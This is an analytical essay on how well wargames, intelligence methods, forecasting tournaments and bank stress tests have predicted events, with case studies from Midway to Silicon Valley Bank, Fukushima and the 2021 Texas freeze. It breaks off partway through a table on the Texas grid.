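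Doane also doubts the story itself. No records of the game survive, and he traces the account to a single eyewitness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, whose 1951 book was wrong about several other things. Fuchida's co-author, Masatake Okumiya, was one of the umpires, so there may be two witnesses, but they told the story together and after the defeat. The story has since grown in the retelling. In *H-006-1*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's overview of the battle, the officer playing the Americans "did exactly what Nimitz did" and the umpire ruled it impossible.

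The Japanese plan assumed that the American carriers would still be at Pearl Harbor, three days' sailing away, when the attack on Midway began. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway 27 May 1942* (2009), a last round of games ended on 25 May and exposed a gap in the air searches that were supposed to find American ships. The fleet sailed two days later. Its reconnaissance in the battle was poor, and Admiral Yamamoto did not know that the American carriers were already waiting north-east of Midway. The search gap is a less famous finding but a more damaging one, because it was specific, would have taken few resources to close compared with the whole operation, and did not depend on a lucky roll of the dice.

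In 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a very large exercise meant to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He struck first with missiles and small boats and, in the exercise, sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The controllers refloated the fleet, as had happened in the Japanese wargame before Midway, though this time no battle followed. They then restricted what Red could do, at one point forbidding its anti-aircraft batteries to fire on an American landing. Van Riper gave up the command in protest.

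Refloating the ships was reasonable, because thousands of real troops were waiting to take part and senior officers argued that the troops would learn little by sitting out the remaining days. The problem was using one exercise both as a rehearsal, which needed the fleet afloat, and as a test of new concepts, which needed an enemy free to sink it. Once the controllers had limited Red's choices, a Blue victory was no evidence that the concepts worked.

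Both cases are hard to judge because umpires sometimes ought to overrule a result. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, complains that war gamers have no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is sound, so organisational politics often settles the matter. An umpire can at least record the original result and the reason for changing it, but Ugaki's reason, if he gave one, is lost.

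### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia was preparing a major attack, including a drive on Kyiv. They began giving these warnings in the autumn of 2021, while French and German officials remained doubtful. But the Americans also expected Ukraine to lose quickly. In early February General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops never took the city and had left its outskirts by early April. Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

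Published wargames had suggested the same. In 2016 RAND reported on repeated games of a Russian attack on the Baltic states, in which Russian forces always reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. The Baltic states are far smaller than Ukraine, so the invasion did not test that result directly. But games like these start from counts of battalions and equipment, and it is easy to assume that the battalions will have fuel and competent officers. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien studied what Western analysts wrote before the war and concluded in 2024 that most had overrated the Russian army and underrated the Ukrainian one.

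One game came closer to what happened. Instructors at Marine Corps University played out an invasion of Ukraine shortly before the real one, and their Russian side faced a hard fight. They published their account within a week of the invasion, when the game already looked accurate. They probably would not have published a game in which Kyiv fell on the third day.

Germany made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union in 1941. Caffrey describes Operation Otto, a German wargame of the invasion whose scenario ended in early November with 240 Soviet divisions destroyed and 60 left. By that date in the real campaign, the Germans had advanced about as far as in the game and had destroyed 248 divisions, but the Soviet Union still had 220 because it had raised new ones. The players had predicted their own army's performance almost exactly, but this didn't help them because they hadn't allowed for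 new Soviet divisions.

### What a single game can tell you

"A single, well-designed game predicts 'a' future, not 'the' future", as Commander Phillip Pournelle puts it in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023). A little arithmetic shows how far short of "the" future it falls. Suppose a planner thinks an operation has either a 20 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of failing, and considers the two equally likely. The staff play it once and it fails. The chance that the higher figure is correct is now

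0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 per cent

which still leaves one chance in four that the plan is fairly good and had a bad day. If the operation succeeds instead, the chance that the higher figure is correct only falls to 33 per cent.

Playing more games helps less than one might expect. A plan that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten of ten independent games about 6 per cent of the time. Games played under the same rules are also not fully separate tests, because an error in the rules, such as making high-level bombers too accurate, affects every game.

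A single game is much better evidence that something *can* happen. Van Riper needed to sink the fleet only once to show that it could be done, provided the game's missiles and boats behaved roughly like real ones. Van Auken's point about dry docks didn't depend on the odds, because any battle that damaged the American ships would have left them thousands of miles from a repair yard, whoever won. In both cases, somebody learned more from how the game unfolded than from who won.

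### Do structured techniques make analysts more accurate?

Intelligence analysts have to judge which of several explanations fits the reports they receive. Some of their methods, unlike wargames, have been tested in randomised trials. The best-known method is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it.

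The analyst begins by listing every reasonable hypothesis and all the evidence, including things that ought to have happened but haven't. These go into a grid. Here is an invented one for an army massing on a border:

| Evidence | Bluff | Limited attack | Full invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks near the border | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Blood supplies sent to field hospitals | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
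| No general call-up of reserves | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The analyst drops the tanks from the evidence because they fit every hypothesis and so can't help to choose between them. The analyst then tries to disprove each hypothesis and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, in this case a limited attack. The analyst next checks how much this conclusion depends on one or two items of evidence. If the report about the blood is false, for example, a bluff becomes plausible again. The final report gives the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and lists future events that would change the ranking.

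Russia sent blood supplies towards Ukraine in January 2022 and later launched a full invasion without a general call-up. An analyst using this grid would have picked the wrong hypothesis. The grid is weak because an entry counts the same whether the evidence nearly rules out a hypothesis or is only slightly surprising under it. The grid also has no place for how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

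Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work however they liked on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) report on accuracy in what appears to be the same group, so the two papers probably describe one experiment. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a person belonged to. Those using ACH were better at telling which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Both groups were prone to the unpacking effect described earlier, in which the probabilities people give to the parts of a question add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

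The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61 per cent without retraining anyone.

Other trials have also found little benefit from ACH. In a 2008 experiment on 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced bias only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. Whitesmith (2019) found no significant reduction in bias. In 2020 Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin tested ACH against a method based on probability theory. Neither method improved accuracy, but adjusting and averaging the answers again produced large gains.

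Defenders of ACH can fairly object that solving a puzzle about tribes, with the percentages supplied, is nothing like judging whether a source is lying. The technique may also help colleagues follow and challenge each other's reasoning, which none of these trials measured well. But the CIA and its counterparts taught it for decades on the grounds that it improves judgement, without checking whether it did. RAND's 2016 assessment found that the American agencies did not systematically evaluate their structured techniques. RAND's own review of a small sample of intelligence reports found that those using the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. This gain in coverage is compatible with the results of the trials, which mostly tested weighting.

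### Global Trends and the forecasting tournaments

Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock also found range without much accuracy when they reviewed the *Global Trends* series in 2012. The series includes the December 2000 outlook that didn't mention al-Qaeda. A new report comes out about every four years and looks 15 to 20 years ahead. The reports did well on trends already under way, such as European integration, and tended to project the conventional wisdom of their day into the future. The first, from 1997, predicted that North Korea would change so much that military tension on the peninsula would disappear. Many other statements used words like "could" and "may", so they couldn't be marked right or wrong. Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the forecasts to include probabilities.

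American intelligence had by then begun paying for a test of whether that was feasible. From 2011 to 2015 its research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether a given leader would lose power by a given date. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Saying 50 per cent every time earns a steady 0.25, so a forecaster gains nothing by being vague.

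The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. Less than an hour of training in probability improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Working in teams also helped, as did putting the best 2 per cent of forecasters together. In the first year the researchers also taught some volunteers to build scenarios, which seems to have helped less than the training in probability.

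These gains are larger and better established than anything in the ACH trials, and the methods cost little. However, the gains apply to questions that resolve within months, because a 4-year tournament can't score a 15-year forecast. The organisers also have to write the questions. In the 1930s a good forecaster could have put sensible odds on whether the American fleet would beat the Japanese one near the Philippines. But Van Auken's question about where the winners would repair their ships came up only because students had spent a month playing the campaign.

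## Did bank stress tests warn of the crises that came?

Stress tests are easier to score than wargames because banking crises are more common than wars and leave good statistics. Researchers can compare the tests with what followed in dozens of cases. The tests gave almost no warning of the 2007–09 crisis. In August 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", and the country's three largest banks collapsed within two months. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) quotes that sentence. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis wrote the paper at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and they knew of no system-wide test before the crisis that had detected the danger building up. Tests have done better since then, mostly at estimating how much capital banks need once a crisis is under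 way.

### From a recession to a bank's capital

Borio and colleagues describe a stress test as having four elements: a set of exposures (what the bank has lent and what it owns), a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome. The measure is usually capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. Capital is roughly the most the bank can lose and still repay everyone else.

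Take an invented bank that has lent £100 billion and has £8 billion of capital. A supervisor might test it like this:

1. **Scenario.** World trade slumps.
2. **Economy.** A model of the economy turns the slump into a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 per cent, lasting two years.
3. **Loan losses.** In a normal year 1 per cent of the loans default. Past data suggest that each extra point of unemployment adds 0.8 points, so 5 per cent now default each year, or £10 billion over two years. The bank recovers 60 per cent of that by selling the borrowers' property, and loses £4 billion.
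4. **Capital.** The bank earns £1 billion from its other business, so its capital falls from £8 billion to £5 billion.

Supervisors compare the bank's capital with its assets, weighted by risk. If the weighted assets come to £80 billion, the capital ratio falls from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent, and the bank passes because the minimum is 4.5 per cent.

Suppose the slump arrives and unemployment rises exactly as the scenario specified. But lenders have grown careless since the supervisor collected the data, and each extra point of unemployment adds 2 points to the default rate instead of 0.8. Then 11 per cent of the loans default each year and the bank loses £8.8 billion. It is left nearly insolvent, with £0.2 billion of capital, even though the scenario was right about unemployment.

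In the United States, the supervisor runs these calculations with its own models, while European banks use theirs and supervisors challenge the results (Camara, 2025, *Ten years of bank stress tests in Europe and the United States*). Both approaches mostly calculate how a slump affects banks and leave out most of the effects that banks' reactions have on the economy. Banks in trouble stop lending to one another, sell assets quickly and refuse new loans, which deepens the slump that hurt them. Borio and colleagues think these feedbacks are the essence of a financial crisis, and that modellers have made little progress in capturing them.

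### Forty-three banking crises

Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, ran the stress tests that supervisors could have run before 43 banking crises in 30 countries, from Britain's in 1974 to those of 2008. For each crisis they built a simple model that predicted economic growth from its own recent past, using only data from before the crisis. Their stress scenario was the largest amount by which growth had ever fallen short of the model's prediction. They applied that shortfall a year before the crisis and compared the resulting drop in growth with the real one. If the test cut growth from 3 per cent to −1 per cent, for example, but growth actually fell to −3 per cent, the scenario was too mild.

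| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than events | Scenario severe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% | 33% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% | 44% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% | 0% |
| After strong growth | 29 | 83% | 17% |
| After weak growth | 14 | 36% | 64% |

The difference between the last two rows matters most, because two thirds of the crises came after strong growth, defined here as an average of more than 2 per cent a year over the previous three years. When the economy was already weak, one more bad surprise was usually enough to match the crisis that followed, but after strong growth even the worst surprise on record was seldom enough.

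Borio and colleagues describe a paradox of financial instability, in which the system "looks strongest precisely when it is most vulnerable". In a boom, few borrowers default, profits are high and house prices make mortgages look safe. A stress test takes its starting figures from the banks' latest accounts, so those figures look healthiest when the danger is greatest.

The model has only one variable and no banks, so it measures how severe the scenarios were, not how much money anyone would have lost. It also leaves out the feedbacks that deepen a crisis and the rescues that limit it. Alfaro and Drehmann looked only at crises, so their figures can't show how often the same scenarios would have been harsher than necessary.

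Supervisors can invent scenarios worse than any on record, but the usual standard is "severe yet plausible", and people judge plausibility by what they have seen. Before August 2007, the interest rate at which banks lent to one another for three months stayed 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above a standard benchmark. During the crisis the gap rose above 3 points. Alfaro and Drehmann think nobody would have accepted a stress test that assumed such a gap. Using longer records would have helped in some places. The Bank of England's Andrew Haldane pointed out that Britain's downturn was not unusual in growth records going back to 1857, though banks have changed so much since then that the earlier records may not be a good guide.

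Two further results are a problem for any test that starts with a recession. First, only just over half of the 43 crises followed weak or unstable economic conditions. In the countries where crises began in 2007, growth stayed at around 2.5 per cent until half a year after the banks' problems started, whereas in a standard test the recession comes first. Second, in 28 of the 43 cases the statistical relationships in the model stopped holding around the time of the crisis, as they did for the invented bank.

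### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The best-documented failure of a single stress test involves Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies set up by the US Congress that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to base their capital requirement on a stress test, and OFHEO spent almost ten years developing one. When the test came into force in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

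Every quarter OFHEO calculated whether each company could survive ten years of trouble in the housing market, combined with either a sharp rise or a sharp fall in interest rates. It based its path for house prices on the slump in Texas and neighbouring states after 1984. Both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

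OFHEO had therefore tested for the kind of event that ruined the companies, a housing slump. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the business, to find out why its results were so reassuring.

One reason is that the scenario was too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall 11 per cent from peak to trough, but nationally they fell 18 per cent. The assumed slump also started late. Prices in the scenario rose by 2 per cent over the first two and a half years, when the risk of default on a new mortgage is climbing.

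The model was wrong too. OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the parameters. Frame and colleagues ran it on the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so the error could not come from the scenario. It still predicted that about 0.5 per cent of the loans would default within two years, but 2 to 2.5 per cent did during the crisis.

Borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, someone who had borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 the figure was sixteen times.

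Frame and colleagues then refitted the model every quarter to the latest seven years of data, as OFHEO could have done. Refitting alone cut the forecasting errors after 2006 by about half. With OFHEO's own mild scenario, the refitted model would have shown a capital shortage at the end of 2007, three quarters before the old model did. By the time of the takeover, its estimate of the losses was more than three times the old model's. The old model would also have shown a shortage at the end of 2007 if it had used the actual fall in house prices. With both corrections and some extra variables, such as local unemployment, the model would have shown the shortage in late 2006, nearly two years before the takeover.

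The last of these results is the least fair to OFHEO, because the researchers chose the extra variables and the price path after the crisis. Refitting the model to recent data would not have required hindsight. But OFHEO had to publish the model in enough detail for anyone to run it, so every change required cumbersome rule-making, and its budget depended on Congress, which both companies lobbied heavily.

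Even the improved test had a serious gap, because it counted only loans already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Taken literally, the improved results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues don't believe. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to add future loans to the test, because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative". Their concern was reasonable, but leaving the loans out amounted to assuming that the companies would stop taking on new business.

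Frame and colleagues fault OFHEO for having house prices rise first in its scenario, but they do not condemn the test merely because events were worse than the scenario. A regulator could always pick a scenario so extreme that no company holding enough capital for it would ever fail, but the drawbacks might outweigh the benefits. The available indices also showed no earlier national fall in house prices on the scale that occurred. They also doubt that an earlier alarm would have ended well, since the companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly or cut back their lending, and a sudden shortage of mortgages might have made the crisis worse.

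Banks' own tests had the same problem with newer products. Borio and colleagues recreated a common type of test on bonds backed by bundles of loans. These bonds were too new to have a record from an earlier crisis, so banks treated them like company bonds with the same credit rating. The recreated test started in February 2007 and applied the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, along with a huge fall in prices. Actual losses were still worse than the test's for every rating except the highest.

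Risk models at the Swiss bank UBS treated a large holding of supposedly very safe mortgage securities as fully hedged and counted the exposure as zero. Borio and colleagues conclude that UBS could have run a stress test with the actual crisis as its scenario and still found nothing wrong.

### Where stress tests have done well

In early 2009, with investors unsure which American banks were solvent, the Federal Reserve and other regulators stress-tested the 19 largest. They found that ten banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Nine raised their share privately within six months, and the Treasury supplied capital to the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, concludes that the test largely met its goals of strengthening the banks and restoring confidence in them.

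Many observers had called the scenario too mild, and unemployment did end 2009 slightly higher than the regulators assumed, at 10 per cent rather than 9.7. But the regulators also assumed that banks would lose 9.1 per cent of their loans over two years, more than in any two-year period since 1921, including the worst of the Depression. Some bankers complained that such losses were consistent with a much deeper recession. By choosing such a high loss rate, the regulators in effect allowed for the possibility that their model was wrong, which OFHEO never did.

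GAO compared the first year's losses with half of the two-year projections:

| Type of loan | Projected for one year | Actual, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

The middle column is rough because losses don't arrive in equal yearly portions. House prices and growth turned out much better than in the scenario, so the lower actual losses don't show that the regulators misjudged the banks. It is also hard to separate the effect of the test from that of the Treasury's promise to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own. That promise may have reassured investors more than the test's calculations did.

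An adverse scenario almost never comes true, so its projected losses can't simply be checked against real ones. Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, got round this by using the two projections that each bank made in the European test of 2014, one for an expected economy and one for a bad one. The difference between them shows how sensitive the bank believed its losses were to the economy. For example, a bank might project losses of 0.6 per cent of its loans if the economy grows by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent if it shrinks by 1 per cent. If the economy then grows by 0.5 per cent, halfway between the two, losses should be about 0.8 per cent. The researchers did a more elaborate version of this calculation for each bank and country, using actual economic outcomes from 2014 and 2015, and compared the results with the losses that the banks reported.

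Across the whole sample, the predictions were not systematically too high or too low. They accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from the baseline projections in 2014, and 21 per cent in 2015. Share prices were also consistent with the predictions, as the shares of banks that the model rated as more exposed reacted more strongly when a country published surprising economic news. The researchers found no favouritism towards large or state-owned banks, and no sign that officials had written gentler scenarios for countries with weak banks.

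Camara and colleagues did find some leniency in the loss estimates. Banks from countries with weaker banking systems, notably Italy, tended to lose more than the model predicted. The 2011 European test did much worse than the 2014 one. Its baseline was too optimistic, and its projections were little help in predicting which banks would do better or worse than that baseline. They attribute the improvement partly to closer checking by the European Central Bank, and partly to the arrangements for rescuing banks that Europe had made by 2014. With those arrangements in place, supervisors had less reason to avoid identifying failing banks.

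This is the most careful back-test of a stress test so far, but 2014 and 2015 were ordinary years, with growth slightly above the baseline. The kind of relationships that held then broke down in 28 of Alfaro and Drehmann's 43 crises. The researchers also had to leave out 32 banks that were restructuring after state rescues, because those banks had followed different rules in the test. They were presumably among the banks a supervisor would most want to know about.

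The pandemic was a harsher test. According to Camara, the European Union's output fell by 5.7 per cent in 2020, more than in the worst year of any European adverse scenario between 2014 and 2023. American output fell by 2.2 per cent, well within the range that the Federal Reserve had tested. No large bank failed on either side of the Atlantic. Banks had much more capital than before 2008. Like the power station's reserve pump, capital could help against a danger that nobody had listed, because it absorbs losses from a virus as well as losses from a property crash.

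It is harder to say how much credit the tests deserve. The capital ratio of the ten largest European banks rose from 10.8 per cent in early 2014 to 14.4 per cent in early 2023, while that of the ten largest American banks rose only from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, even though only the American test feeds directly into capital requirements. New international rules were also pushing capital up everywhere. In 2020, governments paid wages, guaranteed loans and supported businesses on an enormous scale, so many of the losses the capital was meant to absorb never reached the banks.

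### Early warning and crisis management

Borio and colleagues explain the mixed results of stress tests by distinguishing early warning from crisis management. Supervisors originally designed the tests for early warning, which means finding weaknesses in calm times and prompting somebody to fix them. Borio and colleagues consider the tests poorly suited to that purpose but quite good at crisis management, which means working out during a crisis which banks are short of capital and by how much.

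Nearly all the conditions that make a stress test fail in a boom improve in a slump. By early 2009 regulators no longer had to guess which risk mattered, because mortgages were already defaulting. Banks' accounts were already weak, so a moderate further shock was enough to show which banks were in danger. People were also frightened enough to take harsh numbers seriously. Alfaro and Drehmann's table fits this pattern well, since their scenarios were severe enough in most of the crises that began in a weak economy.

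A stress test in calm times still has some value. It forces economists, loan officers and supervisors to discuss the same numbers, and makes banks collect data that they would otherwise throw away. The danger is that a pass reassures people. Borio and colleagues say that the tests before 2007 "lulled policymakers and market participants into a false sense of security". If they are right, those tests were worse than no test.

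They propose making scenarios harsher when credit and property prices have grown unusually fast compared with their long-run trends. Those signals have given fairly reliable warning of crises a few years ahead. A supervisor would then respond to a boom by testing for a deeper fall, instead of being reassured by the banks' excellent results. The rule is sensible for crises that grow out of lending booms, but the next American bank failures were of a different kind.

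### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. It had put a large part of its customers' deposits into bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value because buyers can get new ones that pay more. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about $80 if rates rise to 4 per cent. SVB's losses frightened its depositors, and it could not pay them all when they asked for their money.

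SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 at first required tests of every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $100 billion in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then chose to test banks below $250 billion only every other year. A growing bank also had to average $100 billion over four quarters and go through a long preparation period before it was tested. Tully (2023) recounts in *The Fed's 'stress tests' were supposed to save banks…* that SVB reached that average at the end of 2021, too late for the 2022 round. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that SVB would have faced the test earlier under the previous rules.

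Testing SVB earlier probably wouldn't have helped. The severe scenario for 2022 had three-month US government debt paying 0.1 per cent in early 2023, with inflation at 1.4 per cent. The actual figures were 4.4 per cent and about 6 per cent. Falling interest rates make bonds more valuable, so SVB's bond holdings, its biggest weakness, would have looked like a strength in this scenario. All the banks that took the 2022 test passed.

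The assumption followed from the Federal Reserve's written policy on scenarios. In the speech *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, Barr (2023), the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, explains that the severe scenario must include a rapid rise in unemployment to at least 10 per cent and a steep fall in house prices. The designers set the path of unemployment first, then choose every other number to fit it. In most American recessions, high unemployment has gone with low inflation, and the central bank has cut interest rates. A scenario that follows the policy therefore almost has to include falling rates, whatever the state of the economy at the time.

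Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, defend the logic of the scenarios but criticise the result. They work for the American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby group. They calculate that since 1948 the correlation between changes in unemployment and changes in the three-month interest rate has been −0.10, or −0.20 without the years after 2008, and infer that a plausible scenario would be unlikely to combine rising unemployment with rising rates. But a correlation of −0.10 means that changes in one account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the other, so the historical record gives little reason to rule out the combination. A scenario could also have raised interest rates without changing unemployment, as Hrung and Rothenberg suggest for the future.

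European supervisors had long done something similar. Camara reports that long-term government bond yields in their adverse scenarios were always higher than in the baseline, because the designers wanted to know how banks would cope with more expensive funding. European and US supervisors were therefore preparing for opposite movements in long-term yields, and the Europeans happened to have the direction right in 2023.

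Including rising rates in the scenario would still not have been enough to reveal SVB's weaknesses. Barr describes an extra shock with higher inflation that the Federal Reserve tested on banks with large trading businesses. They fared better than under the standard shock, but the exercise did not examine unrealised losses from higher interest rates, which caused SVB's failure. Banks of SVB's size could also leave such losses on many of their bonds out of their regulatory capital. The main test measures capital and does not model bank runs, so a bank could pass it and still run out of cash. All four elements of the stress test would therefore have needed changing: the scenario, the exposures, the model and the measure of the outcome.

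Credit Suisse collapsed in the same month, and UBS took it over. Its American subsidiary had recently passed the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and two Swiss authorities had tested the parent bank. The Swiss authorities did not publish the parent bank's results, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests had shown any weakness. Shortly before the takeover, the Swiss supervisor announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements.

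Barr concluded that no single scenario can capture everything that might plausibly go wrong at large banks. He proposed adding several exploratory scenarios, which could change freely each year because no capital requirement depends on them. These would cover more risks and might also make it harder for banks to arrange their business around a predictable test. Several scenarios can still all miss the risk that causes the next crisis, but rising interest rates would have been an obvious choice for one in early 2022, when inflation was already above 6 per cent.

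The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate that nobody had needed a stress test to see SVB's condition. He argued that by early March 2023, the ordinary financial reports that banks file with regulators made it obvious that SVB was probably insolvent with its bonds valued at market prices. Kupiec was also defending the 2018 law against those who blamed it for the failure, and signs of insolvency look more obvious in hindsight. But the calculation is much the same as the one for the ten-year bond above, and the supervisors already had the figures.

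## Why do organisations fail to act on scenarios that prove right?

Like bank supervisors, other people have had the right figures and done too little. More than a year before each of the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Texas blackouts of 2021 and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, somebody had described in writing something close to what happened. Few of the people responsible rejected the warning outright. Most put off the decision, and nothing forced them to come back to it.

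### TEPCO's tsunami calculation

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, estimated a 20 per cent chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years, according to the Association for the Study of Failure. The trench runs off the Pacific coast, past the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). No earthquake of this kind was on record off Fukushima, but the experts saw no good reason to treat that stretch as safe.

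New safety guidelines in 2006 required plants to consider tsunamis explicitly. In 2008 TEPCO therefore modelled an earthquake off Fukushima similar to one that had devastated the coast further north in 1896. The highest calculated water level was 15.7 metres. According to Japan Press Weekly, the plant was prepared for 5.7 metres. Most of its reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

Staff told Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July 2008 he chose to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the matter first. The society had still not settled it on 11 March 2011, when a wave of roughly the calculated height of 15.7 metres flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power. TEPCO had shown that figure to the nuclear regulator four days earlier.

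Shimazaki (2017), in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波*, lists the reasons TEPCO later gave for not acting in 2008. TEPCO called the tsunami calculation a mere trial based on unreasonable assumptions, and questioned whether the numbers were reliable enough to change how it ran the plant. Shimazaki is a seismologist who led the work on the 2002 forecast, so he is defending his own science, but the trial calculation did nearly match the real wave. TEPCO also searched for sand left by a great tsunami in the year 869 and reported finding none in the south of the prefecture (TEPCO, 2011). Tsunamis leave patchy deposits, so this was only weak reassurance.

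It was reasonable for TEPCO to ask engineers to check a surprising number, but it did nothing to protect the plant while it waited for the answer, and it had no deadline for acting without one. The company was also more immediately worried about shaking, because an earthquake in July 2007 had shut down its largest nuclear plant, on the other side of the country, and it was spending heavily on protection against this.

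### Was the forecast good enough to act on?

Japanese courts gave conflicting answers to this question over more than a decade. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence, doubting that the 2002 forecast was "objectively reliable". CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, complains in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* that the court ignored the executives' delays to measures their own staff had asked for.

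According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, the Supreme Court accepted in June 2022 that the calculation based on the forecast was reasonable. It still rejected the claims against the government, because the majority thought that a seawall designed for the calculated tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake and hit the site from a wider range of directions.

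A month later, in a suit brought by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found "considerable scientific reliability" in the forecast and thought TEPCO could have taken useful measures in about two years. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals, holding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reports. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the damages because the forecast was not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

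The courts disagreed partly because they considered different remedies. The criminal court of 2019 asked whether the forecast was strong enough to justify shutting the plant down, a demanding test for a forecast that many specialists disputed. The shareholders' court considered measures such as making the buildings watertight, which a company might sensibly take on much weaker evidence.

### The Texas freeze

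In Texas the scenario had already happened, so recognising the risk did not depend on a disputed forecast. In February 2011 a freeze disabled about 200 generating units and forced rolling blackouts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated. They advised plant owners to insulate pipes, heat the small lines that feed instruments, put up windbreaks and inspect everything before each winter. State officials had given much the same advice after a freeze in 1989.

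The 2011 recommendations were voluntary. Texas required plant owners to file cold-weather plans but did not set a temperature at which their plants had to keep working. In February 2021 a longer and more widespread freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million people, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). The state later counted 246 deaths. In FERC's announcement of the new inquiry's preliminary report, its chairman said the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on". Some owners had done some of the recommended work, but evidently not enough of them had.

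The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had also written an extreme scenario for that winter, using the weather of 2011 to estimate demand:

| | ERCOT's extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | about 67,200 MW | 69,871 MW, and perhaps 76,800 MW without the blackouts |
| Generating capacity out of action | about 14,000 MW | 51,173 MW at the worst moment |

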